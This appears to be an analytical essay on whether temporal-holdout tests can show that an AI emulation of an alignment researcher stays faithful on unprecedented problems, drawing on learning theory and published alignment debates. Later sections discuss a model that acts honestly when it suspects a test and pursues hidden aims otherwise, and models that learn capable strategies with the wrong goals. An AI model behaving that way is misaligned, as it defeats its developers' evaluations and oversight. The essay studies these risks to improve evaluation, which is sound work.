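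The same scores could support a small test of individual judgment. Each researcher scored about 54 proposals on average (45 questions × 3 proposals × 4 scorers / 10 researchers). A tester could give a model 40 of one researcher's scores and have it predict the other 14, then repeat this with a colleague's scores as the examples. Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' preferences, but to improve agreement with experts in general. Adding examples to the instructions raised Kimi K3's accuracy from 59% to 66% and lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. Baig and colleagues considered this a flawed shortcut, and for their purpose it was, but a test of emulation would need to measure how often it works.

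Such a test would also need to measure how consistent each researcher is. If a researcher rescores the same pairs of proposals a month later and reverses a third of their preferences, no emulation could reliably predict the original ones. Because the existing scores come from a single round of rating, they also can't show how a person's judgment changes as new results appear. To measure that, a tester would have to ask the same ten researchers to score new proposals a year later, and seal the models' predictions before the scoring starts.

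## Does predicting the next paper imply fidelity on problems nobody has faced?

A temporal holdout can only use problems that somebody has already worked on. Developers would want to consult an emulated alignment researcher about other problems, such as whether a monitoring method will still work on an AI system more capable than any that exists. To trust its answer because of a good test score, they have to accept four premises:

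1. The emulation predicted the researcher's later work without leakage.
2. It succeeded because it had learned how this person thinks, and not only where the field was heading.
3. What it learned also applies to problems unlike any in the test.
4. It will answer real questions in the same way as it answered test questions.

If all four claims are true, the emulation should judge a new problem much as the researcher would. Audits can make the claim about leakage more credible, but a good score is much weaker evidence for the other three.

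### The case for the inference

Evans names three sources of reliable answers for training and testing an AI system: people who rate its output, algorithms that compute the right answer (as in chess), and historical data. No algorithm can compute what a particular researcher would conclude. Raters can only judge whether an answer sounds like hers, and even she might accept a plausible answer she would never have reached. Only the historical data, in this case her work after the cutoff, shows what she actually concluded.

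A holdout also involves some novelty. Every paper began with a problem its author hadn't solved, and a departure takes her into a subject she hadn't worked on. An emulation that consistently predicted departures couldn't be doing so by repeating her old topics and methods.

A few successes of this kind would be strong evidence. Suppose a tester considers two explanations of an emulation's performance. Either it has learned a way of thinking that the researcher carries from one subject to the next, and gets 40% of departures right, or it has learned only her habits, and gets 5% right. It then gets three out of six departures right. That result is

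(0.4 / 0.05)³ × (0.6 / 0.95)³ ≈ 129

times as likely if the emulation has learned her way of thinking. A tester who had given that explanation a 1% chance beforehand should now give it 57%. The calculation leaves out other explanations, though. A model that is simply good at research might also get three out of six, so the tester still needs a matched-history control.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some transfer. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* warns that a good imitator would recover the planning behind a person's decisions. If so, that supports the inference, because a planning process, unlike a list of past decisions, can be applied to a new problem.

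A laboratory that hires a researcher on the strength of her papers expects her to cope with problems that aren't in them. Human brains work alike, so two people who agree on many questions probably reached their answers in similar ways. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that nobody should assume this similarity in a language model, because predicting what a person will write is a different and harder task than being that person. An actress may correctly guess which errors the person she plays will make without being equally prone to error herself. One commenter objects that this argument describes the training task and doesn't establish what the trained model is. The objection is fair, but it leaves open whether the model thinks like the person, and the inference from predicting papers to fidelity on new problems depends on that.

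### False passes and false failures

An emulation can match a researcher's later work just by predicting where the field was heading, as with papers about chatbots after ChatGPT's release. The models that Gu and colleagues tested matched researchers' solutions about as well without the researchers' earlier papers as with them. A correct prediction is more informative when general models fail to make it, as they failed to propose the inoculation experiments in Conditional Misalignment.

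A wrong prediction doesn't prove that an emulation is unfaithful, either. Suppose that at the cutoff a researcher might take up any of three projects, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that the emulation chooses among them with exactly the same probabilities. The chance that it picks the project she picked is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

A perfect emulation would therefore be right 38% of the time. A model that always names her most likely project would be right 50% of the time, although it would behave less like her.

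Running the emulation many times helps show whether its misses are due to chance or to a flaw in the model. If the emulation is faithful, two of its runs should match each other about as often as one run matches the researcher, which is 38% of the time here. If its runs match each other 90% of the time but match her only 38% of the time, they vary far too little. Equal rates don't prove fidelity, because a model that picks at random from ten topics, one of which is hers, would also have equal rates, both 10%.

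Match scores can even favour the wrong emulation. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can make the pile collapse just as the person does. By many measures of similarity, the robot matches the person best by failing every time. Christiano thinks the right emulation would stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Similarly, an emulation that can't produce a researcher's long proofs, but can copy her short comments on other people's papers, might get its best score by writing only comments.

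### What the average hides

Because most papers are continuations, two emulations with the same overall hit rate can differ greatly on departures. Suppose 85% of a researcher's later papers are continuations and 15% are departures. One emulation predicts 60% of the continuations and 5% of the departures, and another predicts 54% and 39%. Both have an overall hit rate of about 52%, but the second is almost eight times as good at departures. A problem that nobody has faced is a departure for everybody, so the hit rate on departures is the one that matters to the developer.

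A developer can hardly tell from one researcher's record which of these emulations it has. At these rates, 20 later papers would include about three departures. Even if an emulation predicted all three, its true hit rate on departures could be as low as 37%, because an emulation with that rate would predict all three about 5% of the time.

A model can also score well on average while never giving a rare but important response. Yudkowsky (2015), replying to Christiano, imagines a remark that a person would make at least once in 100 rounds of giving an AI instructions. If the chance is 3% in each round, predicting that the person won't make the remark is right 97% of the time. But the probability that the person makes it at least once in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%, and a model that always gave the most likely response would never make it. If the remark is an objection to a dangerous plan,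 the model is useless as an adviser despite its high accuracy. An emulation avoids this problem if it gives each response with the same probability as the person, but it would then score lower on a test that counts hits.

### What learning theory can promise

In Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano compares batch and online guarantees, two kinds of mathematical guarantee about a predictor. A batch guarantee applies when the new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. He points out that data collected after training usually come from a different distribution. A temporal holdout consists entirely of data collected after training.

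Under an online guarantee, a predictor's total score over any sequence of cases will be close to that of the best predictor in some comparison group, with no assumption about where the cases come from. In the simplest version, one of *N* candidate predictors is always right. A learner that follows the majority of the candidates that haven't yet made a mistake will make at most log₂ *N* mistakes, because each one eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. With a million candidates, that is at most 19 mistakes. This is negligible over a million predictions, but a researcher may write only 19 more papers, and the learner could be wrong about all of them. The guarantee also covers only the total, so all the mistakes could fall on the few predictions that matter most.

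Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, deal directly with a change of subject. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group of people's email and then has to work for somebody new. They consider models that give yes-or-no answers, and prove that

*ε*_T(*h*) ≤ *ε*_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + *λ*,

apart from a further term that allows for estimating *d* from a limited sample. For an emulation *h*, S would be the kind of problem in the test and T the new kind. The other symbols mean the following:

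- *ε*_S(*h*) and *ε*_T(*h*) are the shares of S and T problems on which the emulation's answer differs from the researcher's.
- *d*(S, T) is the distance between the two kinds of problem. To find it, take any two models of the same type as the emulation and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. The distance is twice the largest difference that any pair could produce.
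- *λ* is the lowest combined error on S and T that any single model of that type could achieve.

The emulation's error on new problems is at most its error on old ones, plus half the distance between the old and new problems, plus *λ*, the combined error of the best model for both. If the emulation is wrong on 10% of the old problems, the distance is 0.6 and *λ* is 0.05, then the upper bound on its error on the new ones is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.45, barely below the 0.50 expected from tossing a coin.

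Ben-David and colleagues measure distances of this kind by training a classifier to tell S problems from T problems. If the best classifier makes mistakes at rate *e*, the distance is 2(1 − 2*e*). A classifier that is wrong 35% of the time gives a distance of 0.6, and one that is never wrong gives 2, at which point the bound gives no guarantee. A tester could measure the distance for a researcher's past changes of subject, where there are examples of both the old and new subjects, but not for a problem that doesn't exist yet, because the classifier would have no examples of it to train on.

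*λ* is even harder to measure, because it depends on how the researcher would answer the new questions. When *λ* is large, no model of the chosen type does well on both old and new problems, so training on the old ones can't produce a model that does. An extremely flexible type of model, such as a modern language model, makes *λ* smaller, since some version of it will fit both sets of answers. But it also makes *d* larger, because two flexible models can agree on every old problem and disagree on all the new ones.

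The tester can therefore measure only one of the three terms, the error on old problems. The emulation could still succeed on new ones, because the bound describes the worst case and a model can do far better. But that success would depend on some similarity between old and new problems that nobody has measured.

### Different models that fit the same record

Christiano makes the same point without the mathematics. Developers can train a model on questions whose answers they know and hope that it will also answer the ones they can't. He thinks this could plausibly work. But many models fit the known answers, and he doubts that anyone can specify which one the training should find without making some unappealing assumption. No test can distinguish the right model from a wrong one unless someone can produce an example that separates them.

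Yudkowsky illustrates this with ten barrels that a person can look inside and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, which turns out to hold white balls. The person finds this mistake absurd, but the prediction was reasonable given the data. The barrels stand for philosophical views that a person's earlier answers don't fully determine. An alignment researcher might write nine papers in which it makes no difference whether she thinks AI systems could deserve moral consideration, and then face a tenth problem where her answer depends on that view.

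The difficulty is greatest with a person's aims. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, discussed an inference much like the holdout inference with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in late 2022. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 that developers briefly train to act exactly like one alignment researcher, Alice. The model has to keep acting like her on research questions unlike any it has seen. Both men agree that a fully faithful copy of her would be safe.

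Soares expects one of two outcomes when the model faces unfamiliar situations. It may imitate Alice's moves without making progress. For example, after examining every neuron in a network, Alice would ask how they fit together, while the model might go back to the first neuron. Or the model may succeed, because it has learned the general strategies she uses on hard problems, such as rethinking her aims, gaining resources and removing obstacles. Soares thinks a model would learn these strategies much sooner than it would reliably learn her values, and would then use them for ends she doesn't share.

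He argues that someone with quite different aims would have behaved much like Alice in the situations she has actually faced. Even a person who secretly wanted to conquer the world wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor way to achieve world conquest. A model can therefore attribute the wrong aims to Alice and still predict her record very well. A temporal holdout would probably catch a model that repeats itself without making progress, but it could easily pass one with the wrong aims.

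Karnofsky thinks the danger is real but much less likely than Soares believes. He thinks a realistic amount of training might be enough to stop a model from doing obviously terrible things, and that AI might do useful alignment research without reflecting much on its own goals. He suggests that Soares should reconsider if AI systems become the main contributors to alignment papers as good as some respected ones while still seeming unreflective in other ways. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2026 are some evidence for Karnofsky's view, although they worked on failures with a measurable score and didn't have to decide what was worth studying.

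A later review of the exchange adds that a person's good record doesn't show what they would do in extreme situations. The reviewer could imagine circumstances that would justify taking over the world, but had never been in them. In those circumstances, an accurate simulation of the reviewer would do something the real person had never done. A commenter on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people may not be safe in extreme circumstances, in which case a faithful emulation wouldn't be either.

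### How much an imperfect copy preserves

Any emulation developers can build will be inexact, and a hit rate doesn't show how it differs from the researcher. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, accepts that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but argues that how quickly this assurance weakens as the imitation gets worse depends on the kind of error. If the imitation is the same person but five IQ points duller, most of the assurance remains. If the only evidence is that human judges can't tell the imitation from a human, there is no assurance that it lacks flaws people can't detect.

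Two emulations could each predict 45% of a researcher's papers even if one is a slightly duller version of her and the other chooses topics exactly as she does but accepts any argument that sounds technical. In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano agrees that nobody can rely on perfect imitation. He would add safeguards, such as a more capable overseer that can examine the imitation's reasoning, and methods for finding the situations in which it is most likely to do harm.

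Another safeguard is to have the emulation detect when it is unreliable. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a method called KWIK learning, for "knows what it knows". In a simple version, a system consults 100 predictors. If the predictors that have been accurate so far nearly agree, the system gives their answer. Otherwise it asks the person and uses the reply to determine which predictors to rely on next time. A developer could build several emulations of a researcher by different methods and consult the real researcher wherever they disagree.

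The method's guarantees are hard to extend beyond small groups of predictors and very simple models. Several emulations of one researcher would also share her record, so after nine red barrels they might all predict "red" for the tenth, and she might never be asked about it. The developer also needs a researcher who is available and can judge the problem herself, but much of an emulation's appeal is that it could work when she can't.

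### Would it answer the same way in use?

An emulation that has learned how the researcher thinks might still not apply that knowledge when a developer asks about a future problem. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if developers know only that they trained a model to predict, they can't safely use it for anything, because its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could be arbitrary. They also need some idea of what the model has learned to predict.

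For example, a developer might ask for the researcher's analysis of a problem that arises in 2035. The model could predict what she would write in 2035, after nine more years of evidence, or what she would write today if she were imagining 2035. Hubinger and colleagues think the models of their time mostly made the second kind of prediction. An early version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as fake, even when it classified the same articles with earlier dates as genuine. This is weak evidence, partly because the model's classification sometimes changed again when the date was 2100.

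One proposal is to train models in date order, so that each step is a real prediction of the future. But most of those steps would cover very short gaps, and a model that learns to predict the near future may not be able to predict much further ahead. The same limit applies to a holdout that covers only the year after the cutoff.

The way a developer asks for help can also change whom the model is predicting. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote the introduction to a report that supposedly contained one. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only a prediction of what such a report would contain.

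A request for exceptional work could make the model stop predicting the researcher. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 was most likely played by people but by 2022 was almost certainly played by machines. Similarly, if a developer asks an emulation for a breakthrough far beyond anything the researcher has achieved, the model may infer that an AI wrote it and predict that AI's work instead of hers. This inference has become more natural since AI began to solve famous open problems. A temporal holdout doesn't test for this failure, because the researcher wrote all the work in the test.

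A more troubling possibility is that a model has aims of its own and only pretends to be a predictor. It could predict honestly whenever it thought it was being tested, and otherwise give whatever advice served its aims. Its test record would be identical to that of an honest emulation, so no holdout score could distinguish them. A point-in-time model would find it harder than a modern one to recognise a test, since it knows nothing from after the cutoff that would show the answers already exist. But it might easily recognise real use if the developer gave it documents about AI systems far more advanced than any it had read about.

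Hubinger and colleagues take this possibility seriously but think it relatively unlikely. Prediction is a simple objective, so they expect training to produce a real predictor more easily than a model with most other goals, and they hope researchers can check by inspecting the model's internal workings. Cohen and Hutter go further, and the six arguments they reject include one about deceptive models that Hubinger and others made in 2019. They reason that training an imitator pushes it towards being indistinguishable from a human, which is a safe target, so anyone who predicts disaster has to show that every step leading to it is plausible. Even if they are right, they have shown only that imitation is unlikely to cause human extinction, and an emulation that is safe in that sense could still give advice that the researcher would never have given.

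### Scoring by distance

Testers can't include a problem that doesn't exist yet, but they can measure how quickly an emulation's accuracy falls as problems get further from the researcher's earlier work. They should calculate each later paper's distance from that work before they see any predictions. The distance could be the share of the paper's references that the researcher had never cited before, or the difference between its embedding and those of her earlier papers. Gu and colleagues measured a similar distance between each researcher's earlier papers as a set and their test papers as a set. It was usually between 0.7 and 0.9 on a normalised scale, but a single figure per researcher can't show which papers were furthest away.

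Because departures are scarce, a tester would have to combine many researchers. Suppose two methods of building emulations have the hit rates from the earlier example, and a tester applies both to 100 researchers with 20 later papers each. Splitting the departures by distance might give this invented result:

| Distance from earlier work | Papers | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 1,700 | 60% | 54% |
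| Departure to a neighbouring subject | 200 | 7% | 44% |
| Departure to a distant subject | 100 | 1% | 29% |
| All papers | 2,000 | 52% | 52% |

Method A fails as soon as a researcher changes subject, so it is unsuitable for advice on unprecedented problems. Method B gets worse gradually. It scores 29% on distant subjects, which is far above Method A's 1% even with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

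Some decline is unavoidable, because papers far from a researcher's earlier work are harder for anyone to predict. The tester should therefore calculate the same figures for emulations with a matched history and with no history. If the matched histories also scored 29% on distant subjects, Method B would have learned to do research in general, but nothing about the individual that carries over to a new subject. If they scored 10%, the 19-point difference would be the best evidence yet that a model of a person can transfer.

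A developer will usually bring the problem to the emulation, so the test should supply the problem too. For each departure, somebody who hasn't read the paper's conclusions could write a neutral description of the problem, and the emulation would then predict the researcher's approach and verdict. This is a harder test of fidelity than predicting her next topic, and researchers' earlier papers have so far helped least on tests of this kind. The tester should also record how long after the cutoff each paper appeared, because a decline caused by the passage of time could otherwise look like one caused by the change of subject.

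The choice of distance measure is a weak point, because a problem can resemble earlier ones and still depend on a view the researcher has never had to express. Most measures based on words or references would place Yudkowsky's tenth barrel right next to the other nine. Experts who haven't seen the predictions could rate how far each later paper relies on a view missing from the researcher's earlier work, and the tester could then calculate accuracy by that rating as well as by distance.

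If accuracy collapses on the test problems furthest from the researcher's earlier work, a developer has good reason not to trust the emulation on anything even less familiar. If accuracy declines slowly, it is reasonable to trust the emulation a little beyond the furthest problem in the test, but the developer still has to judge whether a new problem is only a little further away.
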